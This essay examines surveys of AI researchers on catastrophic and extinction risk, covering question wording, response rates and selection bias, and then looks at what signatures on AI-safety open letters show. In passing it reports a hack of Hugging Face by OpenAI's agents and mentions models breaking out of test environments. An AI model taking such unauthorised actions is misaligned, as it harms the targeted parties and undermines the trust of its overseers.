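The 2024 column is nearly empty because the announcement of that edition gives no estimates. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the findings in its subtitle as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", which suggests that the expected date of HLMI moved closer again. The page calls the 2024 edition the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although the 2023 survey had more respondents. Bettors on Manifold have put a 69% chance on the median for an "extremely bad" outcome rising above 5%. In March 2026 the market's creator was still extending its deadline to wait for the full results.

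In 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. About one in ten gave at least a 25% chance to an extremely bad overall impact. Still, 68% thought good outcomes were likelier than bad ones, though nearly half of them gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad one. Most respondents spread their probabilities across the whole range. Slower progress over the next five years would make 35% most optimistic about humanity's future, while 38% chose faster progress. A larger share, 70%, wanted society to give safety research higher priority.

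The median for an "extremely bad" outcome has been 5% in all three editions with full results. Some of this stability comes from respondents choosing round numbers. In 2023, 57.8% of respondents gave at least 5% and 37.8% gave at least 10%, so a fifth gave an answer from 5% to just under 10%, and presumably most of them answered exactly 5%. The median falls within this group. For it to drop below 5%, about 8 in every 100 respondents would have to move from 5% or more to something lower. For it to rise, up to 12 in every 100 would have to move from 5% or less to something higher.

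Opinion can therefore shift a fair amount without changing the headline median, and it may have done so between 2022 and 2023. The mean probability respondents gave to an "extremely bad" outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share who gave it at least 10% fell by ten percentage points, while the median did not change. Answers to the general extinction question showed no such fall, so these results are not enough to conclude that researchers became less concerned.

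The expected date of HLMI moved 13 years earlier in the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, after changing by only one year in the previous six years. Even the newer date may be too late. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of actual progress and found that AI experts had expected too little, though they did better than superforecasters.

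### How much the wording changes the answers

The survey's largest inconsistency is between its forecasts about tasks and its forecasts about jobs. Some respondents gave dates for HLMI, which is about tasks. Others gave dates for the *full automation of labour*, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. A job consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. Yet in the 2023 forecasts, HLMI reaches a 50% chance by 2047 and full automation only by 2116, 69 years later. The gap was 77 years in 2016 and 104 in 2022.

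Grace and colleagues don't know why the two questions get different answers. Only the HLMI question includes an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the question about full automation, respondents also estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation they expect to be among the last to go. Thinking about particular jobs may bring obstacles to mind. Some respondents may also have ignored the instruction to consider what is feasible and imagined how long employers would take to adopt the machines. Anyone who quotes 2047 as the date when AI could do all human work is using the earlier of the two conflicting answers.

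The format of the question also affects the answers. In 2023, respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years put a 50% chance on HLMI within 17 years. For those who were given years and asked for probabilities, the figure was 34 years. The published date weights both formats equally because nobody knows which is more accurate.

The extinction answers are also inconsistent. The question about losing control of AI produced higher answers than the general one, with a median of 10% instead of 5%, even though loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. The 2023 means differ by 3.2 percentage points, about 2.7 times the standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation, and the 2022 answers differ in the same direction. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman similarly found in the 1980s that people often judged a detailed scenario to be more probable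 than a broader one that included it. Naming a cause may make the outcome easier to imagine.

The mean probability for "extremely bad" on the overall-impact question was 9%, although largely the same people gave means between 14% and 19% on the extinction questions. Some of them may think that humanity could permanently lose its power without the result being extremely bad. Or people may assign less to the worst outcome when they have to divide 100% among five. Adding a 100-year limit to the extinction question made little difference, with a mean of 14.4% against 16.2% for the general version. Either most people who fear extinction expect it within a century, or they paid little attention to the limit.

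Differences like these can double or halve an estimate. If the result of Karger and colleagues' experiment with rare-event odds and the "1 in X" format held for AI researchers, it would matter far more, because a millionfold drop would turn an estimate of 5% into 1 in 20 million.

Grace gives several reasons to doubt that ESPAI's respondents mean anything so small. Someone whose real estimate is 0.0001% but who feels obliged to type a whole number would naturally choose 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents gave 10% or 50%, and it is hard to believe that they also meant a tiny number. Researchers who have thought a lot about the subject have probably come across the odds of other rare events, yet their estimates are similar to everyone else's or somewhat higher.

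These are good arguments against reading 5% as one in millions. They don't rule out a smaller effect from the answer format, and nobody knows whether people judge better in percentages or in "1 in X" form. The lightning example in Karger's experiment may itself have lowered answers. AI Impacts could test how the format affects its own respondents by giving the "1 in X" version to a random tenth of them, since its software already assigns versions at random.

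### Whether the questions or the funder push the answers upward

Thomas Dietterich complained in Scientific American that many of the survey's questions lean towards doom and that some assume high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist. The magazine published his criticism after headlines in January 2024 announced a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity.

AI Impacts replies that critics misunderstand the survey's contents. Half of the respondents considered everyday risks, such as misinformation, inequality and authoritarian rule, before they saw any mention of extinction. The overall-impact question offers as many good outcomes as bad ones. Dietterich is right that respondents have to assume HLMI when they answer it. But they don't have to assume it for the extinction questions, and the average answers to those are higher, so the assumption can't be what inflates the estimates.

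His criticism applies better to some other parts of the survey. One set of questions summarises Stuart Russell's warning that advanced AI may follow its instructions to the letter and miss what people wanted, then asks whether the problem is important. Another presents the case for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems that do research make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Neither passage gives the opposing case. Reading one of them might make respondents more worried when they reach the extinction question at the end. Since only about 300 people, chosen at random, rated the explosion argument in 2023, anyone can test this by comparing their extinction estimates with everyone else's in the anonymised answers that AI Impacts has released.

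Dietterich also objects to asking for guesses at all. AI Impacts answers that governments have to guess anyway, because any decision to speed up or regulate a technology depends on a guess about how things will turn out. It adds that people used to say nobody working in AI was worried about existential risk, and that even a very uncertain estimate of 5% refutes this. The second point is convincing, but it shows only that researchers haven't ruled out a catastrophe, and their numbers could still be worthless as forecasts.

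The grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which also funds a good deal of AI safety research, paid for the 2023 survey, and this invites suspicion of bias. Grace responds that funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, so the team has little reason to please any funder. Much of the money also went to respondents, and it would be odd to spend about $100,000 on reducing bias only to reintroduce it for the funder's sake.

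Readers have to take Grace's word for the team's motives, but they can check how it ran the survey. The team registered its plan for the survey and the analysis in advance and published the questions and anonymised answers, which makes the results hard to manipulate. A sponsor's interests could still affect which topics a survey covers, and that would be a version of Dietterich's complaint.

### What the missing 85% could change

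In 2023, 15% of the researchers with working addresses responded, which AI Impacts says is a respectable rate. Michael Hamilton's analysis of 199 surveys found a median rate of 26%, but suggested a rate of about 10% for surveys with more than 20,000 invitees. A survey of life scientists got 15.7%, and a similarly recruited 2025 survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues got 4%. These comparisons show that the team did its job well, but not whether the researchers who didn't reply think like those who did.

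The most cautious approach is to assume nothing about the 85% of researchers who did not respond. On the overall-impact question, 57.8% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. With a 15% response rate, they make up about 9% of everyone the survey reached (0.15 × 57.8%). The true share among everyone reached would be that 9% if every non-respondent would have given less than 5%, and about 94% (9% + 85%) if they all would have given 5% or more. That range is so wide that it gives almost no information.

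Both ends of that range are very implausible, because each would require everyone who didn't respond to an email about AI progress to hold the same view of catastrophic risk. The survey's other checks help show how far inside the range the true figure is likely to be.

About 95% of people who answered any of the survey reached the final page, so few can have quit because they objected to the questions. Grace tested the worst case, assuming that those who dropped out or skipped the extinction question were the least worried, and the median was still 5%.

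AI Impacts estimates that around 15% of the people who looked at the survey left without answering anything, which would be roughly 490 people alongside the 2,778 who responded. Including them would lower the share giving at least 5% from 58% to about 49% if they all would have answered below 5%, or raise it to about 64% if they all would have answered at least 5%. Most of them probably left before the third page, where extinction first comes up.

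The remaining 15,000 or so people never looked at a question. Most of them knew only that the survey was about the future of AI progress and paid $50. Those who recognised the team could have guessed more, and Grace thinks AI safety researchers are probably keener to take part. But at most 10.3% of respondents were AI safety researchers. Even if all of them gave 5% or more and were removed, the share of remaining respondents who gave 5% or more would still be 47.5 out of 89.7, or 53%.

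Grace's best evidence on selection bias comes from respondents who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, meaning the subject had come up in conversation a few times at most. Their median probability for extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, the same as for the whole group. People who have hardly considered AI risk are unlikely to take a survey because of it, so keen activists can't be the source of the 5%. The equal medians don't prove that the two groups hold the same range of views, because so many answers cluster at 5%. Respondents who had thought a lot about the subject had a median of 9%.

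Grace and colleagues also looked up public information on 369 people who had responded and 589 who hadn't. People in industry were only 61% as likely to respond as the average invitee, women 66%, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations 69%. Most of these large differences hardly affect the result, because the groups gave similar answers. Women expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but they were only about a tenth of the sample. People in Asia were somewhat less likely to respond, and those who had studied there gave a higher median estimate of risk, so correcting for this would raise the overall estimate. The comparison can't show whether people who responded held different opinions from people of the same sex, employer and seniority who didn't.

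We can calculate how big such a hidden difference would have to be. Among respondents, the ratio of "worried" researchers, those who give at least 5%, to the others is 57.8 to 42.2, or 1.37. If worried researchers are $k$ times as likely to respond as the others, the ratio among all the researchers invited is $1.37/k$.

| Worried researchers' response rate, relative to others | Worried share of all invitees |
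|---|---|
| Half as likely | 73% |
| Equally likely | 58% |
| 1.37 times as likely | 50% |
| Twice as likely | 41% |
| Three times as likely | 31% |
| 5.5 times as likely | 20% |

The claim that most AI researchers see at least a 5% chance of catastrophe is therefore fairly fragile. It fails if worried researchers were more than 1.37 times as likely to reply as others, and response rates in industry and academia differed by at least that much. The claim that a substantial minority see such a chance is much harder to overturn. For the true share to be below a fifth, worried researchers would have to be more than five times as likely to answer an email that doesn't mention risk, which seems unlikely given that so few people left after seeing the questions.

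A better answer would require responses from some of the people who ignored the emails. AI Impacts suggests offering a few invitees much more than $50, to see whether the extra researchers who accept give different estimates. In 2024 it tried a cheaper method, a link for explaining why they were declining, but only 12 of the tens of thousands of invitees used it. Two of them said they declined partly to prevent the consequences they expected from this kind of research. One concern was that long-term risks draw attention away from systemic problems.

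## Surveys that ask different questions and get different answers

In its ESPAI surveys, AI Impacts asks researchers for a probability. Other teams have asked them to name their greatest worry, to say whether a catastrophe is plausible, or to choose between faster and slower development. Some of the results seem to contradict ESPAI's. In the best-known example, a team at University College London (UCL) found that only about 3% of researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry.

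### One greatest worry

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They collected the names of 165,226 authors from 43,325 AI papers posted on the preprint server arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024. In June 2024 they emailed a random sample of 99,516 of these authors, without offering payment, and analysed 4,260 responses. About three-quarters of the respondents worked at universities or research organisations.

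The open question received written replies from 3,718 of the 4,260. The team sorted these answers by hand into about fifty categories, with up to three categories per answer. The table shows the four most common categories, followed by five that concern advanced or unsafe AI.

| Category | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
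| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Safety (unspecified) | 1.6% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

The most common category accounts for only about a tenth of the answers. Existential risk ranks sixteenth, a little behind privacy (4.0%) and well ahead of environmental damage (1.3%). Its small share doesn't necessarily mean that AI researchers don't care about it, since few people would conclude that about privacy from a similar figure.

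The 3.4% also depends on how the team divided answers into categories. ESPAI counts disempowerment together with extinction, but O'Donovan and colleagues put it in its own category. Their sample answer for that category describes the "eventual disempowerment of humans" as AI systems become more capable. Their example for "safety" is someone who thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most mental work, is approaching before anyone is ready for it. The last five categories in the table add up to 12%. Because one answer can count in several of them, the share of people who named some worry of this kind is between 4% and 12%. The upper figure is a high estimate, since some of these answers probably had nothing to do with catastrophe.

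### The case against asking for probabilities

O'Donovan and colleagues chose an open question because they think ESPAI's approach is mistaken. They argue that asking researchers for the probability of extinction treats them as having privileged knowledge of the future. Work they cite by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie suggests that the people closest to a technology tend to be less certain about it than people one step removed. They also argue that turning everyone's view into a percentage reveals little about that uncertainty or about the diversity of opinion, and gives researchers no way to describe the risks in other terms.

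The complaint about diversity is weak, because ESPAI's published answers vary widely, and the variety is lost only when someone quotes the median alone. The complaint about uncertainty is better, because the data don't distinguish a researcher who types 5% after years of thought from one who types it to reach the next page. A researcher who thinks no meaningful number exists can skip the question, but the survey doesn't record why.

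An open question that asks for "one thing" misses every worry below the first, however serious. It is also a poor test of O'Donovan and colleagues' conclusion that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than as potential superintelligence. A researcher can expect machines to match human intelligence and still worry most about what criminals will do with them. In the same survey, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable and only 24% disagreed, though the team did not define AGI, so respondents may have had quite different things in mind.

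Bao and colleagues surveyed 2,352 AI scientists, in a study that O'Donovan and colleagues consider more robust than most. To capture mixed feelings without asking for forecasts, they grouped respondents by how they rated a range of risks and benefits. The largest group, 41%, saw both high risks and high benefits. In the UCL results, 87% of researchers said that AI's benefits outweigh its risks or that the two are in balance. People with mixed feelings are hard to identify in those results, because someone who expects both a cure for cancer and a serious chance of disaster could choose "balanced", as could someone who expects little of either.

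### The dispute over the response rate

AI Impacts has in turn criticised the UCL survey, in comments on an earlier report of its results. It acknowledges that the survey was 53% larger than the 2023 ESPAI but considers its methods worse in most of the ways that matter. The UCL survey had a response rate of 4%, compared with 15% for ESPAI. AI Impacts also says that the UCL team didn't appear to report any effort to reduce or measure non-response bias, didn't select the survey population transparently, and apparently excluded 20% of the completed surveys.

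The 2026 paper answers some of this. It explains how the team built its list of authors and randomly drew names from it, and it partly explains the exclusions. Of 5,318 completed surveys, the team kept the 4,260 whose respondents had clicked "yes" on a consent form. Researchers have to respect consent, and there is no obvious reason why people who missed the form or refused consent would hold unusual views about extinction.

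AI Impacts' survey, ESPAI, had a higher response rate than the UCL survey, but the size of the gap depends on who is counted. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6% for the UCL survey, counting everyone who started it. AI Impacts puts the UCL rate at 4%, counting only the people whose answers were analysed. ESPAI's 15% counts anyone who answered at least one question, so the comparable UCL figure is between 4% and 7.6%. ESPAI's response rate was therefore at least about twice as high. This is probably partly because AI Impacts paid participants and sent more reminders, while the UCL team paid nothing and sent only two.

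A low response rate leaves more room for bias, and O'Donovan and colleagues accept that people who like answering such questions probably aren't perfectly representative. But bias would have to be extreme to change the main finding. Suppose that researchers whose greatest worry is existential risk were half as likely to respond as everyone else. They make up 3.4% of respondents, and everyone else makes up 96.6%. Doubling the 3.4 to correct for the missing replies gives a ratio of 6.8 to 96.6, so their true share would be 6.6%. AI Impacts' criticisms are good reasons to distrust small differences between the categories, but they don't explain why the figure is 3% rather than 30%.

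### How a 5% median and a 3% "greatest worry" can both be true

In a hypothetical example, 100 researchers answer both questions. They give these probabilities that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, and three of them also name such a catastrophe as their greatest worry.

| Probability of existential catastrophe | Researchers | Of these, name it as their greatest worry |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15 | 0 |
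| 1% | 25 | 0 |
| 5% | 20 | 0 |
| 10% | 30 | 1 |
| 50% | 10 | 2 |
| Total | 100 | 3 |

When the answers are sorted by size, the 50th and 51st are both 5%, so the median is 5%. Sixty of the 100 researchers give at least 5% and forty give at least 10%, which is close to the actual results of ESPAI's overall-impact question in 2023. But 97 say something else worries them more.

One of the thirty researchers in the 10% row might believe that AI-made misinformation is already damaging elections in her country. She could honestly say, without contradicting herself, that there is a one-in-ten chance of something far worse in a few decades and that misinformation worries her more now.

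The 5% is a median probability estimate and the 3% is the share of researchers who named existential risk, so it makes no sense to ask which is higher. You can also infer very little about one from the other. If the 97 researchers with other worries all changed their estimates to 0%, the median would drop to 0%, and if they all changed them to 10%, it would double. In both cases, the share naming existential risk would stay at 3%.

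A 5% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths, far more than most people would predict from fraud or biased software. Researchers who ranked their worries by expected deaths would put extinction first, but in the example, 57 of the 60 who gave it at least a 5% chance do not. Perhaps they care more about harm that is close or certain, or feel they can do nothing about extinction. Or they may not really believe the number they gave, as O'Donovan and colleagues' doubts about such questions would suggest. The published results can't distinguish between these explanations, because each team asked its respondents only one of the two questions.

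### How bad a "catastrophe" has to be

Researchers can also agree that a catastrophe is possible without estimating how likely it is. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed specialists in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. They analysed answers from 327 people who had recently co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues, about 5% of those eligible. Of these, 36% agreed it was plausible that decisions made by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

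"Plausible" has no fixed meaning, so a researcher who puts the chance at 1% might agree and another who puts it at 5% might not. The statement is also narrower than ESPAI's general extinction question because it mentions only decisions made by AI systems, which seems to leave out a terrorist who uses AI to design a weapon. But it is broader in that the catastrophe need not be existential, since an all-out nuclear war might leave many survivors. Some respondents told the team that the comparison with nuclear war was too strong and that they would have agreed with milder wording.

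Press coverage made the result sound more dramatic. Improve the News' *Survey* reported in its headline that 36% of researchers "fear" a "nuclear level" catastrophe, but they had agreed only that it was plausible, which isn't the same as fearing it. The article also reports that nearly three-quarters of the researchers believe AI could "soon" bring revolutionary change to society, whereas the statement they agreed with covered the whole century.

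*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) uses a much lower threshold for catastrophe. It was a *Delphi study*, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after reading one another's ratings and reasons. The 272 participants came from the AI industry, universities, government and the community, according to the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026). In late 2025 they rated 24 types of AI risk over the following five years. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but Saeri and colleagues state that it did not influence the results.

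A harm counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did comparable damage to something intangible, such as democracy. Assuming that companies and governments took no extra precautions, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching that level by 2030. These are some of their average estimates:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030, no extra precautions | With practical, cost-effective precautions |
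|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

These numbers are far higher than ESPAI's 5% and cover a much shorter period, but they concern much smaller disasters. Hurricane Katrina cost more than $100 billion, so a single very expensive cyberattack could qualify. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent and that some experts may have concentrated on whichever harm was easiest to quantify. They also report means, not medians. Forecasters in earlier tournaments, where a catastrophe meant hundreds of millions of deaths, put the risk from AI by 2030 at well under 1%.

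It is tempting to combine the 18 risks into one overall probability. If each had exactly a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

$$1 - 0.9^{18} \approx 85\%$$

Saeri and colleagues warn against this kind of reading, because they didn't ask for a combined probability and the risks are probably correlated. Some also overlap. For example, an AI system that helps someone build a biological weapon could count as both a dangerous capability and a weapons risk. If all the risks were different descriptions of the same few events, the overall chance could be as low as that of the largest single risk, 21.5%. The study is therefore more useful for comparing risks than for estimating the overall chance of disaster.

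### Questions about pace and direction

Many surveys ask what the field should do instead of asking for predictions about catastrophe. In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 respondents. O'Donovan and colleagues describe it as an attempt to clarify issues that researchers felt the public debate was misrepresenting. Asked to choose between two priorities, 77% preferred designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, and 23% preferred pursuing AGI directly. Most respondents (76%) also thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

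Neither answer shows how likely respondents thought a catastrophe was. Almost anyone could favour an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, even someone who thinks extinction is impossible. Doubts about scaling are more relevant, because a researcher who thinks AGI needs a new idea may expect more time to prepare. But the question was only about scaling, and someone who doubts it will lead to AGI may expect another route to work. AI experts have also tended to underestimate recent progress, so the share who doubt scaling may well be lower than 76% by now.

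Seventy percent of the AAAI respondents also opposed halting research aimed at AGI until there is a way to control it fully. That seems hard to reconcile with a more recent survey, reported in November 2026, in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*).

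This could reflect a real change of mind. The hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and the warnings from company staff all came after the AAAI survey. But "slowing or stopping" combines two very different policies, and someone can want a modest slowdown while opposing a halt. A news report is not enough to choose between these explanations. Anyone citing the figure as evidence of growing alarm needs the original questionnaire, the list of people invited and the name of the sponsor.

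In earlier surveys, researchers' answers about the pace of AI development depended heavily on the wording of the question. When ESPAI asked which pace would make researchers most optimistic, nearly as many chose slower progress as faster. The UCL survey asked whether AI should be developed "as quickly as possible", and Tech Brew (2025) reports that four in ten disagreed and 29% agreed. That result makes researchers look more cautious, but "as quickly as possible" is an extreme position that people happy with the current speed would also reject.

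How fast researchers want AI developed is also a poor guide to how much they worry about extinction. In the UCL survey, researchers who believed AGI was inevitable were more likely than others to name existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry, and also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible.

### How much the sampling frame matters

The effect of a sampling frame is clearest when different groups answer nearly the same question. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leading figures in existential risk work, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The 59 respondents who agreed to publication gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%.

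ESPAI's 100-year question covers nearly the same outcomes over a similar period, and its median answer was 5%. The lowest answer from the summit was also 5%.

The comparison is imperfect because the summit's question included every cause of extinction, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, and because more than two years of rapid AI progress separate the surveys. Respondents also disagreed about what disempowerment means. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad. Still, selection is probably the main reason for the gap. People who consider an existential catastrophe very unlikely seldom make a career of preventing one or get invited to meetings about it. The 25% figure reflects what specialists in existential risk believe, and presenting it as the view of AI researchers would be misleading.

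The surveys also define "expert" differently, as the table shows. A dash means that no response rate is given.

| Survey | Who answered | Response rate | What they had to do | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language technology, 2022 | 327 authors in natural language processing | About 5% of those eligible | Agree or disagree that an AI catastrophe as bad as nuclear war is plausible | 36% agreed |
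| ESPAI, 2023 | 2,778 authors at six AI venues | 15% | Give the probability of extinction or similar disempowerment | Median of 5% or 10%, depending on wording |
| UCL, 2024 | 4,260 authors of AI papers on arXiv | 4% to 8% | Name one greatest worry | 3.4% named existential risk |
| AAAI, 2025 | 475 respondents | – | Choose between research priorities | 77% put an acceptable balance of risks and benefits first |
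| Delphi study, late 2025 | 272 AI-risk experts | – | Rate 24 risks over five years | At least a 10% chance of catastrophe from 18 of them |
| Safety leaders, February 2026 | 59 summit attendees | – | Give the probability of extinction or disempowerment by 2100 | Median of 25% |

Surveying a different group of researchers would probably change the UCL result much less. Among researchers who thought AGI was inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry, compared with 1% of those who thought it wasn't. A survey of only the first group would still find about 95% naming something else.

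### How much the question matters

The same researchers can look very worried or hardly worried about personal data, depending on the question. When the UCL team let them choose several possible negative impacts from a list, using people's data without consent was among the three most common choices. In an open question about their single greatest worry, only 4.0% named privacy and 1.1% named the way companies obtain training data.

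The Delphi study contains a similar reversal. Saeri and colleagues asked experts to rate the severity of each risk and, separately, to pick the three that concerned them most. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked 20th out of 24 for severity but eighth among the top concerns. This may be partly because experts rated severity only for risks in their own area but could choose their top concerns from the full list. Saeri and colleagues also suggest that people may weigh things the severity scale doesn't capture.

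The summit's attendees were asked where the existential-risk community should direct more or fewer resources. Despite their median of 25%, they leaned slightly, on average, towards spending less on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, while 73% wanted more spent on preventing people from using AI to seize power. The question was about changes to current spending, so an attendee could think that an AI takeover is the greater danger but that enough people are already working on it.

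## What a signed statement shows

Survey respondents can disagree or give a low number, but readers of an open letter can only sign it or not. The value of the list of signatures depends on how the organisers collected the names, what the text commits a signer to, and how many others could have signed.

### How organisers put a statement together

Non-profits organise most of these statements. According to the technology site Notebookcheck, the non-profits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI organised *Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 request from staff of frontier AI companies.

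Every claim in a draft gives somebody a reason not to sign, so drafters who want rivals to sign the same statement tend to keep it short. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked AI companies to pause part of their work, in an open letter several hundred words long. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic didn't sign it. Two months later all three signed the Center for AI Safety's statement, which is 22 words long and contains no specific request. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told The New York Times that a long list of policies would have diluted the message.

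The July 2026 letter is about 160 words long and contains neither "pause" nor "extinction". In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks this is why so many people signed. The drafters asked for preparation instead of action, chose the unfamiliar word "pace" over "pause" or "slowdown", and didn't spell out the worst dangers. This approach seems to have appealed to people like Vie McCoy of OpenAI, who opposes stopping AI development but called this the first such letter to be "meaningfully reasonable".

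Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, went through the letter clause by clause and found most of it too soft. He suspects that ordinary readers will take "address emerging risks" to mean models that break out of test environments, while many signers mean AI that could replace humanity. Mowshowitz agrees that the ambiguity is deliberate and thinks it was the right choice. The ambiguity may well be good politics, but it makes the letter weaker evidence of what signers believe, because two people can sign the same clause with different dangers in mind.

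Organisers usually approach well-known people in private before publishing a statement. A famous name reassures the next person asked and gives reporters a headline. Private circulation also reduces the risk for company employees, since signing alongside your chief scientist is safer than signing alone. John Schulman of Thinking Machines gave a related reason for signing in July, which was to help establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be needed. This means that worried people learn that others agree with them, and know that the others have learned it too.

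The institute published names on the pause letter before checking them, and the early list included Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun. LeCun hadn't signed and said he disagreed with the letter's premise. The institute then stopped displaying new names until its staff could catch up on vetting.

Anonymous signatures are harder for outsiders to check. A copy of the launch-day list for *Pacing the Frontier* has 1,134 entries, and 267 of them give an employer but no name. One OpenAI employee is listed as "Roon", the name of a popular social media account. He says he signed with his real name but the organisers preferred the pseudonym. Readers have to trust the organisers that the anonymous signatories exist and work where they say they do.

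The organisers released the letter on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). People could keep signing after the release, so the total in a news story depends on the day. The total rose from 1,134 to 1,171, then to 1,224 the next day, and the programmer Simon Willison gives 1,324 by 2 August. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies once it was public, so their employees who signed after that took less of a risk than those who signed before.

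### The main statements and who stayed away

| Statement | Organiser | Released | What signers ask for | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter | Future of Life Institute | March 2023 | A pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | More than 30,000 in the end, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk |
| Extinction statement | Center for AI Safety | May 2023 | That the risk of extinction from AI be a global priority | More than 350 at release, mostly researchers and executives |
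| Call for red lines | French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society, and a research centre at Berkeley | September 2025 | An international agreement on enforceable limits by the end of 2026 | More than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates, and over 70 organisations |
| Superintelligence statement | Future of Life Institute | October 2025 | A ban on developing superintelligence until two conditions hold | More than 800 at release, from AI scientists to Prince Harry and Steve Bannon |
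| *Pacing the Frontier* | Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI | July 2026 | US support for an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI research | 1,134 employees of frontier AI companies at launch, 1,324 five days later |

Signature counts are a poor measure of researchers' support for a text. Anyone could sign the pause letter, which is partly why it has far more names than the extinction statement. No major company paused, and *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* notes that research continued.

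LeCun publicly rejected both of the 2023 texts. Andrew Ng called the pause a terrible idea, and Sam Altman said the letter lacked technical nuance about where a pause was needed. A few company insiders signed the red-lines call, including Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed neither that call nor the superintelligence statement, which proposed banning what their companies say they are trying to build.

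The 2026 letter had much more senior signatories from the industry. Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed it, and Ilya Sutskever had joined them by August. Mowshowitz noticed that SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, was conspicuously absent. On the day Meta's chief scientist signed, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival labs' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*.

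Altman and Demis Hassabis aren't among the leading signers listed at launch, but that doesn't make either an opponent. OpenAI endorsed the letter, and Altman told a podcast soon after the hack that the pace of development might have to be managed so society can adapt, Axios reports. Hassabis has publicly supported having the ability to slow down, as one of his employees pointed out when she signed.

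### What a signature commits someone to

Signers of the extinction statement agree only that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Someone could sign it whether they put the chance of extinction at 0.5% or 90%. Signers may also want different policies, such as a ban on superintelligence or more money for safety research at their own company.

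Some direct evidence suggests that people who agree with the sentence give very different estimates of the risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* asked 89 people at a Harvard talk whether they agreed with the sentence and how probable they thought the risk was. Before the talk, 93% agreed with the sentence, but only 57% put the risk at 40% or higher. So at least 36% of the audience (93% minus 57%) agreed that extinction risk should be a priority while giving it less than a 40% chance. This audience was unusually worried, and estimates among AI researchers who agree with the sentence probably extend much lower.

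The pause letter demands more. A signer endorses a specific policy with real costs, so they must think the danger is large enough to justify it. The letter gives no number, but a signer who reasons about costs and benefits has to accept something like

$$\Delta p \times L > C$$

where $C$ is the cost of the pause, $L$ is the loss from a catastrophe, and $\Delta p$ is how much the pause lowers the chance of one. If the catastrophe would be 1,000 times as bad as the pause, then the pause needs to cut the risk by only 0.1 percentage points. Someone with a fairly low estimate could therefore sign, provided they thought six months would help. The letter also mentioned misinformation and lost jobs, so a signer needn't have been thinking of extinction at all. When Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two students at MIT, interviewed early signers in 2023, few of them expected the pause to happen.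 For these signers the policy was mainly a way to get attention.

Signers of the red-lines call agree that governments should set limits by a certain date, but the text leaves the limits to be negotiated. One signer may want to keep AI away from nuclear weapons but not object to AI that improves itself, while another may care only about preventing self-improvement.

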